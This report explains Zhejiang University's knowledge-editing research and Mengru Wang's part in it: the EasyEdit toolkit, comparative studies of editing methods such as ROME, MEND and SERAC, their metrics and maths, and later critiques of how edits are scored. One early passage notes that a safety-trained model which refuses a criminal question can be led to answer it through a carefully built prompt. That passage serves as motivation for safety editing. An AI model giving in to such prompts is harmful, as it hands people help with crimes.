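# Mengru Wang's part in Zhejiang University's knowledge-editing research: EasyEdit and the editing studies

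## What knowledge editing is, and which of the group's papers Wang co-wrote

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing how a trained language model answers on one matter without retraining it and, ideally, without changing anything else. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output, and editing corrects the model afterwards.

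ZJUNLP, the natural language processing group around Ningyu Zhang and Huajun Chen at Zhejiang University, built EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for knowledge editing, and published two studies that compare editing methods. Mengru Wang, a researcher in the group, co-wrote the toolkit paper and the second study. She is also first author on the group's paper about using edits to make models safer.

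### Why edit a model at all

A model has no information more recent than its training data, so one trained before an election will go on naming the previous president. It also repeats errors from its training text. *EasyEdit* (Peng Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the toolkit, starts from these two problems. (Peng Wang is a colleague of Mengru Wang.) Harmful answers are another reason to edit a model. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Mengru Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?" A safety-trained model refuses this query when it is asked directly, but may answer when an attacker places it inside a carefully built prompt.

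Retraining could fix such faults, but it takes too much compute to be worth doing for one wrong fact. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples, takes less compute but still a lot. Peng Wang and colleagues list its problems: the model overfits when it has only a handful of examples, it can lose abilities it gained in its original training (catastrophic forgetting), and the new answer does not always carry over to related questions. Some variants use less compute by training only a small number of weights, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, note that people mostly use these to raise performance on a task, and that their value for edits was largely unexplored.

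Prompting puts the new fact into the model's input, either by hand or through a retrieval system, and leaves the weights unchanged. But the model does not always follow the prompt, and results vary with the prompt's wording and the choice of examples. A long list of corrections can also exceed the model's input limit, which mattered more in 2023 than it does now. Retrieval also adds noise, such as passages that fit a different question.

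Knowledge editing is related to continual learning, which tries to add new tasks without losing old ones, and to machine unlearning, which only removes knowledge. In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues credit only knowledge editing with precise control over what changes, but this is better read as its aim than as an established result. A form of fine-tuning confined to one layer did best overall in their tests, and some of the methods that count as editing just put the new fact in the prompt. Editing is distinguished mostly by its purpose, a targeted change with few side effects, rather than by any single mechanism.

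### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

Methods that do change the weights have to choose which ones. The models in question are transformers, which consist of a stack of near-identical layers with two main parts each. Attention lets each position in the text draw on other positions. The feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. For an input vector $x$ it computes

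$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = m\,W_V + b_V = \sum_i m_i v_i + b_V, \qquad m = \phi(xW_K + b_K).$$

The matrix $W_K$ projects $x$ into a space that is typically four times as wide, the function $\phi$ acts on each entry, and $W_V$ projects the result back. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of this formula. Each column of $W_K$ acts as a key, $m_i$ measures how strongly the input matches key $i$, and $v_i$, the $i$-th row of $W_V$, is the value retrieved. The output is the sum of these values, each weighted by its $m_i$.

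Mor Geva and three co-authors set out this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They pointed out that the MLP differs from an explicit key-value memory only in that it lacks the softmax that normalizes the match scores. They conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the input text, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that follow the pattern.

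*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), a critique, traces how this claim about patterns of text became a claim about facts. Damai Dai and colleagues wrote a fact as a triple (Canada, capital, Ottawa) and argued in 2022 that a small group of MLP neurons, typically in the topmost layers, holds it. They called these "knowledge neurons". In the same year Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed the editing method ROME, used a causal test and concluded instead that an MLP in the middle layers retrieves the fact and attention at the top copies it to the output. Locate-then-edit methods follow directly from this work. They find the weights thought to hold the fact, then rewrite them. The EasyEdit paper adopts the key-value view, and DINM, the method in Mengru Wang's detoxification paper, edits the second matrix, $W_V$, of one chosen layer.

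There are good grounds to doubt that the formula shows a particular fact is in particular rows, though nobody disputes the algebra itself. Dai's and Meng's groups already disagree about where a fact sits. More seriously, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Peter Hase and co-authors that how well an edit works is unrelated to where causal tracing, Meng's test, places the fact. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was in the changed weights. The survey also relays the objection that MLP neurons can show patterns a linguist would recognize without "storing" knowledge in any ordinary sense. Its own causal analysis tended to locate the entity rather than the whole fact about it.

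### What an edit is, and how to score one

The group's papers take their definition of an edit from Yao, Peng Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, who in turn build on earlier work by Eric Mitchell and colleagues. Write the model as a function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. An edit consists of an input $x_e$ and a target $y_e$ that the model does not yet return, so $f_\theta(x_e) \neq y_e$. The edited model $f_{\theta_e}$ should then satisfy

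$$x \in I \;\Rightarrow\; f_{\theta_e}(x) = y_e, \qquad\quad x \in O \;\Rightarrow\; f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x).$$

The in-scope set $I$ usually contains $x_e$ and its "equivalence neighbourhood" $N$, which consists of rephrasings of the same question. The out-of-scope set $O$ contains unrelated inputs, whose outputs should not change.

Yao and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes a model's answer about which university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. Their question and its consequence appear in two rows of the table below. The other rows could use any rewording of the question and any unrelated question.

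| Measure | Test question | Before the edit | Wanted after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | Trinity College | University of Michigan |
| Generalization | Where did Watts Humphrey go to university? | Trinity College | University of Michigan |
| Locality | What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | Ottawa |
| Portability | Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies? | Dublin | Ann Arbor |

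Reliability, generalization and portability are all accuracies, and one formula covers them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_{\theta_e}(y' \mid x) = y\}.$$

Only the test set $D$ differs. For reliability it is the edited pair itself, for generalization the neighbourhood $N$, and for portability a separate set $P(x_e, y_e)$ of questions that follow from the edit. Locality has no correct answer to compare with. It is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the edited model's output matches the old model's:

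$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x) = f_\theta(y \mid x)\}.$$

A model that wrongly named Toronto as Canada's capital before the edit must still do so afterward to score well on locality. This rule is right for a measure of side effects, but it means a model can have high locality and still give wrong answers.

The definition does not cover portability. Its two-case formula allows only $y_e$ or the old output, and Ann Arbor is neither. The 2024 study's definition conflicts with portability more directly. It requires all knowledge other than the edited piece to stay the same, which, taken literally, forbids the changes that portability demands. In the study's own example, if the US president is edited from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the First Lady has to change too. In practice, the group treats portability as an extra test on top of the definition.

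Yao and colleagues test it in three ways. The first replaces the subject's name with an alias, asking about "PR domain containing 16" after an edit about the gene PRDM16. The second reverses the relation, asking who the new spouse is married to after an edit to Wenxiu's spouse. The third adds one step of reasoning, as in the questions about Humphrey's city and the headquarters of the company that made the Volvo B12M bus. GPT-4 writes these reasoning questions and their answers, and the researchers keep only those whose second fact the model can already supply. If a model cannot place the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, a wrong answer about Humphrey's city would not show whether the edit had worked.

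Later papers adjust the list slightly. Zhang and colleagues merge reliability and generalization into one score, "edit success", because an edit should change a fact and not just one phrasing of it. They also score fluency, a measure of how varied the edited model's word sequences are, because some edited models start producing repetitive text. The toolkit paper also scores efficiency, the time and memory an edit takes, which Yao and colleagues had already measured.

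These scores normally judge each edit in isolation. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Mengru Wang co-wrote, tested what happens when two edits affect the same fact. For example, a first edit might change Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a second might change Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should then no longer treat Marie and Jacques as married. The researchers measured how far the probability of the outdated fact fell after the second edit in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters and are very small by present standards. On GPT-J, ROME scored a perfect 100 on single edits, and it cut the outdated fact's probability by 94% when the second edit directly overwrote the first. When the second edit changed the relationship from the other person's side, as in the example,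 ROME cut the probability by 0.06%, while plain fine-tuning of one layer cut it by 97%.

Li and colleagues also made an edit and then tried to undo it with a second one. The model did not fully return to its earlier state. It became less able to give other correct answers to the question, such as both Scranton and America for Joe Biden's birthplace. Good scores on the four measures therefore don't show whether many related edits can coexist in one model.

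### Wang's record

Mengru Wang has co-written several of the group's papers on editing and its successor, steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. The table below lists five of these papers. The newest, *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is about steering. The table also includes the first of the two comparative studies, which she did not co-write, because readers could easily mistake it for hers.

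| Paper | Date | Her position | Stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Wang and colleagues, *EasyEdit* | August 2023; ACL 2024 | 7th of 14 | Co-author |
| Li and colleagues, *Unveiling the Pitfalls* | October 2023 | 4th of 6 | Co-author |
| Yao and colleagues, *Editing Large Language Models* | EMNLP, December 2023 | Not an author (8 authors) | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Study* | January 2024 | 6th of 22 | Suggested organization, proofread |
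| Mengru Wang and colleagues, *Detoxifying Large Language Models* | ACL 2024 | 1st of 10 | First author |
| Xu and colleagues, *EasyEdit2* | EMNLP 2025 | 5th of 10 | Co-author |

ACL and EMNLP are the main conferences in natural language processing. Yao and colleagues cite an early version of the EasyEdit paper with eleven authors, with Mengru Wang sixth. The published version has fourteen, with Wang seventh.

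According to the contributions statement at the end of the 2024 study, Wang and Xin Xu "suggested organization and proofread the whole paper", while other people started the research, drafted the sections, built the benchmark and ran the experiments. Her contribution to this much-cited study was therefore editorial. She is the lead author of the detoxification paper.

Mengru Wang did not co-write *Editing Large Language Models: Problems, Methods, and Opportunities*, by Yao and colleagues, although all eight of its authors have written other papers with her and its code is in the EasyEdit repository. The Wang listed second is Peng Wang. Mengru Wang's own papers depend on this work. The EasyEdit paper takes from it the division of methods into memory-based, meta-learning and locate-then-edit families, and the 2024 study follows its accuracy measure and much of its portability test.

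Her name is also common, and automatic listings combine work by different people. An entry for "Mengru Wang" in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the 2024 editing study with a paper on suppressing vibration in beam bridges and another on detecting heartbeats by radar. Co-authors and affiliation are a safer way to identify her work. The editing, detoxification and steering papers list Zhejiang University as her affiliation or that of her co-authors. *Mengru Wang*, a speaker page on the conference-talk site Underline, describes her as a student there and includes knowledge editing and safety among her topics.

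The ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists fourteen papers on its page *Mengru Wang*, and Ningyu Zhang and Huajun Chen are both co-authors of nine of them. Wang is first author of two more of those nine: a 2024 review of how language models hold and use knowledge, and a 2025 paper on a steering method called Steering Target Atoms. The oldest paper listed, a 2022 study on extracting relations from text, shares no co-author with the others. It may be her earlier work or that of someone with the same name, and this report does not count it because it has no link to the group.

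## How the group's two studies compared editing methods

Yao and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and colleagues (2024), who included Mengru Wang, each compared the main editing methods on the same models and data. Their scores are now out of date because the models are old and small, and because critics showed in 2025 that the usual way of scoring edits made them look far more successful than they were. The comparisons are still useful for understanding how the methods work and where they fail.

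### Four ways to make an edit

SERAC leaves the original model unchanged. It stores each edit in a memory and adds two smaller networks. The first is a classifier that computes how likely a new question is to fall within the scope of a stored edit. If there is a match, the second network, a "counterfactual" model, answers based on the question and the best-matching edit. Otherwise the original model answers. The result therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy and the counterfactual model's capability.

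IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, together with worked examples retrieved from a store. Some examples repeat a new fact ("copy"), some apply it to a reworded question ("update"), and some show an unrelated question whose answer stays the same ("retain"). IKE requires no training, but it makes every prompt longer.

MEND starts from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight to make the new answer more likely. Applied directly, one gradient step changes a lot besides the target fact. MEND therefore trains an auxiliary network, on many example edits, to turn the raw gradient into a better-behaved update. For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 weights the gradient has 67 million entries, too many for a network to process directly. But for a single token it is always the product of two vectors, the layer's input $u$ and the error signal $\delta$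 at its output:

$$\nabla_W = u^{\top}\delta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W \propto \tilde{u}^{\top}\tilde{\delta}.$$

The auxiliary network only has to transform $u$ and $\delta$, which together hold 20,480 numbers.

ROME changes one matrix, the $W_V$ of an MLP layer that causal tracing picks out. Let $m_e$ be the activation vector $m$ that this layer computes at the last token of the subject, for example "Watts Humphrey". ROME first searches for an output vector $v_e$ that would make the model answer "University of Michigan". It then looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that turns $m_e$ into exactly $v_e$ and otherwise disturbs the layer's output on ordinary text as little as possible. With the activations from a large sample of Wikipedia text as the rows of a matrix $M$, and the bias left aside, the problem is

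$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert M(\hat{W} - W_V) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_e\hat{W} = v_e.$$

This is least squares with a linear constraint, which a Lagrange multiplier solves. Setting the derivative to zero gives $C(\hat{W} - W_V) = m_e^{\top}\lambda$, where $C = M^{\top}M$ and $\lambda$ is a row of multipliers. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and using the constraint to find $\lambda$ gives the update:

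$$\hat{W} = W_V + \frac{C^{-1}m_e^{\top}\,(v_e - m_e W_V)}{m_e C^{-1} m_e^{\top}}.$$

The bracketed term is the difference between ROME's target output and the layer's current output. The factor $C^{-1}m_e^{\top}$ reduces the change along directions that are heavily used in ordinary text.

The formula requires $C^{-1}$, which exists only if the sampled activations span the whole space. If one neuron is never active on the sample, its column in $M$ is all zeros, so $C$ has a row of zeros and no inverse. The objective then does not penalize changes to that neuron's weights, however large they are.

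### The 2023 study

Yao and colleagues tested these methods and several others on T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used ZsRE, a dataset of questions about a subject, and CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for the model to adopt. They made one edit at a time, scoring and undoing each before making the next. The table shows part of their results on GPT-J, in percent. FT-L is fine-tuning confined to the layer that ROME edits, and "one-hop" is the portability test that needs one extra step of reasoning.

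| Method | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE locality | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact locality | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 99.78 | 98.89 | 5.53 |
| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 | 99.61 | 35.57 | 55.38 |
| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 73.80 | 93.75 | 11.34 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 99.80 | 93.61 | 50.91 |
| FT-L | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 99.90 | 1.02 | 1.34 |

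SERAC and ROME scored high on the first three measures but much lower on the one-hop measure. SERAC gave the new answer to nine edited questions in ten, but drew the right consequence only about one time in twenty. ROME and IKE did so about half the time, which surprised the researchers. Most methods also failed to reverse a relation. MEND scored zero on that test and ROME scored 46.42, while IKE scored 92.96.

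ROME's results depended heavily on the model. Its reliability on ZsRE was 99.34 on GPT-NeoX-20B but 22.23 on OPT-13B, and it failed to edit T5-XL at all. The OPT-13B score was low because $C$ was not invertible, and using an approximate least-squares solution did not solve the problem. Locality on OPT-13B was 99.74, but that score is not very informative because most of the edits failed. OPT-13B may also be harder to edit in general, since IKE, which requires no matrix inversion, fell to 69.97 on it.

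The study also made edits one after another without undoing them. ROME held up through 10 edits but had degraded after 100, while MEND had already declined significantly after 10. SERAC, which does not change the original weights, stayed generally stable. The researchers attributed the declines to each edit moving the model further from its original state. ROME's formula is consistent with this explanation, because $C$ and the choice of layer both come from the unedited model.

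Speed comparisons also need to account for setup time. MEND made ten edits in about half a second and ROME took 147 seconds, but MEND first needed over seven hours of training on three GPUs, and SERAC needed over 36 hours. ROME also requires setup, since computing $C$ can take hours or days.

### The 2024 study and KnowEdit

Zhang and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups, by analogy with stages of human learning. Methods that resort to external knowledge, such as SERAC and IKE, show the model the new fact or send the question elsewhere. Methods that merge knowledge into the model add a learned vector to its internal activations, $h_{\text{final}} = h + h_{\text{know}}$. T-Patcher, for example, adds one neuron per corrected mistake. The remaining methods, including MEND and ROME, edit the model's weights. The researchers call this last stage "mastery", but their portability scores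 give little reason to think that a model with edited weights has mastered the new knowledge.

The group also assembled KnowEdit, a benchmark of six existing datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of edit | Material | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | Insertion | Facts added to Wikidata after July 2022 | 1,266 |
| ZsRE | Modification | Answers to questions about a subject | 1,230 |
| WikiBio | Modification | False sentences in biographies written by GPT-3 | 1,392 |
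| WikiData counterfact | Modification | Invented facts about well-known subjects | 885 |
| ConvSent | Modification | Sentiment about a topic in conversation | 800 |
| Sanitation | Erasure | Private details, such as a home address | 80 |

All the experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat. The main results changed in November 2024, when the group improved its implementation of AdaLoRA (a method that trains small added matrices) and fixed computational bugs affecting ROME and MEMIT (an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once). The scores below are the corrected ones. The study's text still gives ROME's score on Sanitation as 90%, but the corrected table has 85%.

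| Method | ZsRE edit success | ZsRE portability | ZsRE locality | Sanitation edit success | Sanitation locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.67 | 56.48 | 30.23 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| ICE (new fact in the prompt) | 66.01 | 63.94 | 23.14 | 72.50 | 56.58 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.00 | 58.03 | 75.76 | 2.50 | 65.50 |
| MEND | 96.74 | 60.41 | 92.79 | 0.00 | 5.29 |
| ROME | 96.77 | 52.63 | 53.67 | 85.00 | 50.31 |
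| FT-L | 53.93 | 45.64 | 73.42 | 0.00 | 14.78 |
| FT-M | 99.98 | 60.31 | 89.78 | 75.00 | 47.07 |

FT-M performed best overall. It fine-tunes the same layer as FT-L and differs only in its training objective. FT-L uses the prediction at the last token of the prompt to raise the probability of every word of the answer at once, while FT-M trains the model to produce the answer token by token, as fine-tuning normally does. This change raised edit success on ZsRE from 54% to nearly 100%, so much of fine-tuning's earlier poor results came from FT-L's unusual objective.

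ROME's locality on ZsRE was 99.19 in the 2023 study and 53.67 in the later one. These scores are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and different locality questions. The older ZsRE questions came from an unrelated dataset, and the group replaced them with a new set. The group's locality tests now include other facts about the edited subject, which an edit is much more likely to disturb.

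The methods did poorly at erasing private details, which meant getting the model to reply "I don't know" when asked for them. ROME achieved this for 85% of the items but changed about half of the answers it should have kept. SERAC had no effect. No method scored above 63% at changing the sentiment of a conversation, either.

The researchers checked for wider damage by making five edits in a row and then running general tests. Most scores barely moved. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model scored 45.39 before editing and 45.19 after editing with ROME, but only 34.60 with FT-L. Five edits is a very mild test, and MMLU could hardly have detected harm because the unedited model scored only 6.87 on it. Random guessing on that four-option multiple-choice exam gives about 25, so something was probably wrong with how the test read the answers. In a separate run with up to 1,000 edits,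 FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA all dropped sharply on every measure.

The study also examined whether causal tracing, the "locate" step in ROME, finds where a model stores facts. The researchers traced the fact that SMAP, a pop group, was created in Japan. They also traced a question that depends on that fact (the language is Japanese) and an unrelated fact about what type of group SMAP is. If tracing located facts, the traces for the related pair should have been more alike than those for the unrelated pair, but all three pointed to around layer 5. A similarity score computed over two larger datasets also showed little difference between related and unrelated facts. The method seems to find where the model processes the name "SMAP", which is a weak basis for choosing which weights hold a particular fact about the group.

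### What stricter tests found

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama-2-7B-chat had answered wrongly, used six methods to edit in the right answers, and asked the questions again under realistic conditions. On average, the edited models got 38.5% right, compared with 96.8% on the usual test.

They mainly blame teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer so far and checks only the next token. Their example is the question of who wrote "If I Were a Boy", with the target "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model wrongly starts with "Beyoncé". The test replaces this with "BC", and the model correctly continues with "Jean". It gets three of the five words right and scores 60%. Without these corrections, the same model answers "Beyoncé is the writer", which scores zero.

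Yang and colleagues also changed the test one condition at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. The table below gives their results for ROME, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it.

| Test condition | ROME's reliability (%) |
|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0 |
| Model generates freely, cut off at the target's length | 85.1 |
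| A language model judges the whole answer | 78.3 |
| Model decides where to stop | 55.6 |

The largest drop comes from the last step. Teacher forcing supplies the length of the answer as well as its words, and without it edited models often keep generating after the answer is complete. One model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. This is a real problem for users, but it is different from failing to learn the fact, and the 38.5% figure combines the two.

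This criticism applies to the group's 2023 study, which Yang and colleagues cite as an example of the usual test. Whether it also applies to the 2024 study is less clear. That study describes its answers as freely generated, but its experiments ran on EasyEdit, whose original test is listed in the toolkit's news log as "token-level teacher-forcing". The scores suggest that the 2024 study used teacher forcing. On ZsRE with Llama-2-7B-chat, Yang and colleagues' version of the usual test gives MEND 96.7% and ROME 96.4%, almost exactly the 2024 scores. Their realistic test gives MEND 28.8%, ROME 74.1% and FT-M 56.2%. The order of the methods also changes, so FT-M's first place in the 2024 study may partly reflect the scoring.

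Results look even worse after long sequences of edits. After 1,000 edits, reliability in Yang and colleagues' realistic test averaged 9.3% across all six methods. FT-M kept 40.5%, while the other five averaged about 3%. But FT-M preserved little of the models' other knowledge, with locality of 20% on one model, 7% on another and below 1% on the third. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) also describe a significant decline in both new and retained knowledge as edits accumulate.

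He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, compared twelve methods under free generation. After sequential edits over the full ZsRE set, ROME and MEND scored at or near zero on all four measures. AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME that tries to keep its changes from affecting preserved knowledge, reached 69.49 for reliability on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 8.56 for portability. Its locality score was 8.38, but the unedited model scored only 14.26, so locality seems to have been measured by correct answers rather than unchanged ones.

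They also measured how editing affected the mathematical performance of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its average score over five benchmarks fell from 53.47 before editing to 50.73 after ten ROME edits and to zero after a hundred. Ten MEND edits also reduced it to zero. AlphaEdit left it almost unchanged, at 53.12 after a hundred edits, so a method can change weights without causing this collapse. These results suggest that the 2024 study's check after five edits was reassuring only because it stopped early.

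A simple baseline that stores new facts as text, retrieves the relevant one and adds it to the prompt beat every weight-editing method in this comparison. On the same Llama model, it scored 84.40 for reliability and 46.41 for portability. This is strong evidence against editing weights to keep facts up to date. Zhang and colleagues had argued that weight edits have one advantage over prompts, which is that a user who has the weights cannot simply remove the edits. But the old fact may survive such an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) traced "superficial" edits partly to attention heads in later layers that still carry the original knowledge and that ROME does not change.

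### Replies and later work

The group accepted the point about testing and added the stricter test to EasyEdit on March 4, 2025, within weeks of the *Mirage* preprint. It thanked Wanli Yang for contributing the test and described it as closer to real-world requirements. The older test remained available.

Yao, Chen and colleagues go further in a blog post, *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, and describe the field as still in its infancy. Two of the six authors, Yunzhi Yao and Shumin Deng, had also written the 2023 study, though the post lists them at other universities and Wang is not an author. The six authors note that AlphaEdit scores 91.13% on reworded questions after sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, but that the text the edited model writes in practice remains unsatisfactory. A model edited to know a company's new chief executive may name the right person when asked directly, then return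 to the old one when the fact comes up in a story.

Other researchers have tried to make weight editing work over long sequences of edits, and EasyEdit's news log lists two of their methods. UltraEdit, added in June 2025, keeps updating the statistics it uses for normalization as edits arrive. According to the log, it can make 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes and scales stably to millions. SimIE, from October 2025, aims to restore the single-edit performance of older methods when edits accumulate. If these results hold when models generate text freely, they resolve the objection about scale, but speed and stability don't show that a model can reason from the knowledge it has gained through editing.

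Fine-tuning now looks better than its early scores suggested. FT-M scored far higher than the specialized methods after 1,000 edits in the *Mirage* tests, but it damaged unrelated answers too much to be a solution in that form. Testing has also changed. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) uses free generation as a core measure and notes that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but degrade substantially without it after aggressive changes to the weights.

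## How the EasyEdit toolkit works

In early 2023, editing methods were difficult to compare fairly because they differed in their code, their input formats and the tests their developers used. A gap between two published scores could come from the setup rather than the method. Anyone proposing a new method also had to get the older ones running first. Peng Wang and colleagues built EasyEdit because the field had no standard implementation. According to the EasyEdit news log, the project started in March 2023 and had its first release in July.

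Neither the EasyEdit paper nor the EasyEdit2 paper states who wrote which part of the software, so Mengru Wang's share of the code is unknown.

### One edit, step by step

The paper's worked example uses MEND to make a model name Joe Biden as US president. (The text describes the model as LLaMA, but the code loads the settings for GPT2-XL. The steps are the same for either.)

The user first loads a file of hyperparameters, which are the settings for one method on one model. They include which layers to change, and the defaults differ a lot between methods. On Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, ROME changes one matrix in layer 5, MEMIT changes one matrix in each of layers 4 to 8, and MEND changes the MLPs of the last three layers.

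Next the user supplies the prompt, "Q: The president of the US is? A:", and the target, "Joe Biden". The user can also add a reworded prompt to test generalization, and questions to test locality and portability. In the README, the guide on the front page of the code repository, one locality prompt is "Larry Bird is a professional", which the model should still complete with "basketball". A harder version begins with a false statement about another player, "Grant Hill is a professional soccer", and the model should still give "basketball" for Magic Johnson.

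The user then passes all this to the `edit` function of the Editor, the part of the software that runs the process. The Editor converts the input to the form the model needs. For GPT-style models, which continue a text, it joins the prompt and the target into one sequence. For T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing, it gives the target to the writing part.

The Editor then calls `apply_to_model`. Every method has its own version of this function, with the same kinds of input and output. The function returns the edited model and a copy of the original values of whichever weights it changed. MEND's version computes an update with its auxiliary network and ROME's solves for a new matrix, but the code around them stays the same. This shared interface makes the comparison possible. It also makes the toolkit easy to extend, because a developer can add a method by writing one such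 function and a class for its settings.

Finally, the Editor returns the edited model and its scores. The current version scores the model both before and after the edit. The pre-edit scores matter because a model may already answer some test questions correctly.

MEND and SERAC use extra networks that must be trained first. The Trainer module trains them on a set of example edits, combining a loss for failing to produce the new answers with a loss for changing unrelated ones. It then saves the trained network, and the user enters the file's location in the settings. After that, MEND runs like any method that needs no training.

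### When the old weights come back

The toolkit can make edits singly, in batches or in sequence. Write $E$ for an editing method, $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $(x_k, y_k)$ for the $k$-th edit. Then

$$\text{single: } \theta_k = E(\theta_0;\, x_k, y_k), \qquad \text{batch: } \theta' = E(\theta_0;\, \{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)\}), \qquad \text{sequential: } \theta_k = E(\theta_{k-1};\, x_k, y_k).$$

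In single editing, EasyEdit restores the original weights after testing each edit, so every edit starts from the same model. Batch editing makes $N$ changes at once, tests them and then restores the weights. In sequential editing, each edit is applied to the model left by the previous one, and EasyEdit tests the model after the last edit. The `sequential_edit` switch selects this mode.

A user therefore cannot predict from high scores in single mode what will happen to a model that has to keep all its edits. The paper's overview lists MEND and ROME as supporting sequential edits, but this only means the software can run them that way. In the 2023 study, both had degraded by the time they had made 100 edits in a row.

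Only GRACE lets users undo one edit in a sequence without losing the others. It stores replacement activations in a separate "codebook", so each edit has an entry to delete. ROME and MEND write all their edits into the same matrices, so they have no separate entry for each edit.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

Peng Wang and colleagues tested eight methods on ZsRE, the question-answering dataset from the earlier studies. The table also shows the computing resources needed for ten edits, measured on the older LLaMA-7B. KN is the "knowledge neurons" method of Dai and colleagues.

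| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Time for ten edits (s) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 57.82 | 8.46 | 42 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 | 4.57 | 52 |
| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 | 6.39 | 46 |
| KN | 28.95 | 28.43 | 65.43 | 37.18 | 425.64 | 42 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 | 187.90 | 31 |
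| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 | 169.28 | 33 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 | 142.68 | 28 |
| FT-L | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 | – | – |

No single column is enough to judge a method. GRACE gives the new answer 99.22% of the time when the question has exactly the edited wording, but almost never when the question is reworded. Its perfect locality is therefore less impressive, since a method that changes almost nothing has few side effects. The facts that IKE adds to the prompt carry over to rewordings, but they also affect unrelated questions, so its locality is only 69.19.

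SERAC's scores are nearly perfect except on portability, where it gets 57.82. The researchers conclude that it "completely fails to propagate the edited knowledge", because the small model that answers in-scope questions can't recall enough related facts. GRACE's results support that conclusion, though it seems harsh for a score above 50. Edits made with GRACE hardly carry over even to rewordings, so its 56.87 on portability is probably close to what the model would score with no edit. SERAC, MEND and ROME are all within a point of that. If so, only IKE, which scores about eleven points higher than GRACE, and perhaps MEMIT show much sign of carrying the edit through to its consequences.

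The paper's abstract also reports that knowledge editing beats traditional fine-tuning on reliability and generalization. The table doesn't support this for every method, since KN scores far below FT-L and GRACE fails on generalization. More importantly, FT-L is a weak form of fine-tuning, as the 2024 study's results for FT-M showed. EasyEdit added FT-M in March 2024, after a user suggested it in the project's issue tracker.

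ROME scored far lower on locality in the 2024 study, which used the same dataset and the chat version of this model, so most of that drop probably comes from the study's new locality questions. All these scores predate the stricter test that the toolkit gained in 2025.

MEND takes about 0.6 seconds per edit and ROME about 19, but MEND needed seven hours of training in the 2023 study. Saving about 18 seconds per edit, MEND would make up for that training time after roughly 1,400 edits, not counting ROME's own setup.

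The faster methods also need more memory. ROME used 31 GB and MEND 46 GB, and the README lists 60 GB for plain fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B. Few consumer graphics cards have even half the memory ROME used. A beginner could more easily start with GPT2-XL, which needs 6 to 13 GB depending on the method.

### EasyEdit2 and steering vectors

In April 2025 the group released EasyEdit2, which changes a model's behavior while it runs. As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of activations $h$ at every position. Steering adds another vector $v$ to it at one or more layers:

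$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model the opposite way. The later layers use $h'$ instead of $h$. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as honesty or cheerfulness corresponds to a direction in activation space.

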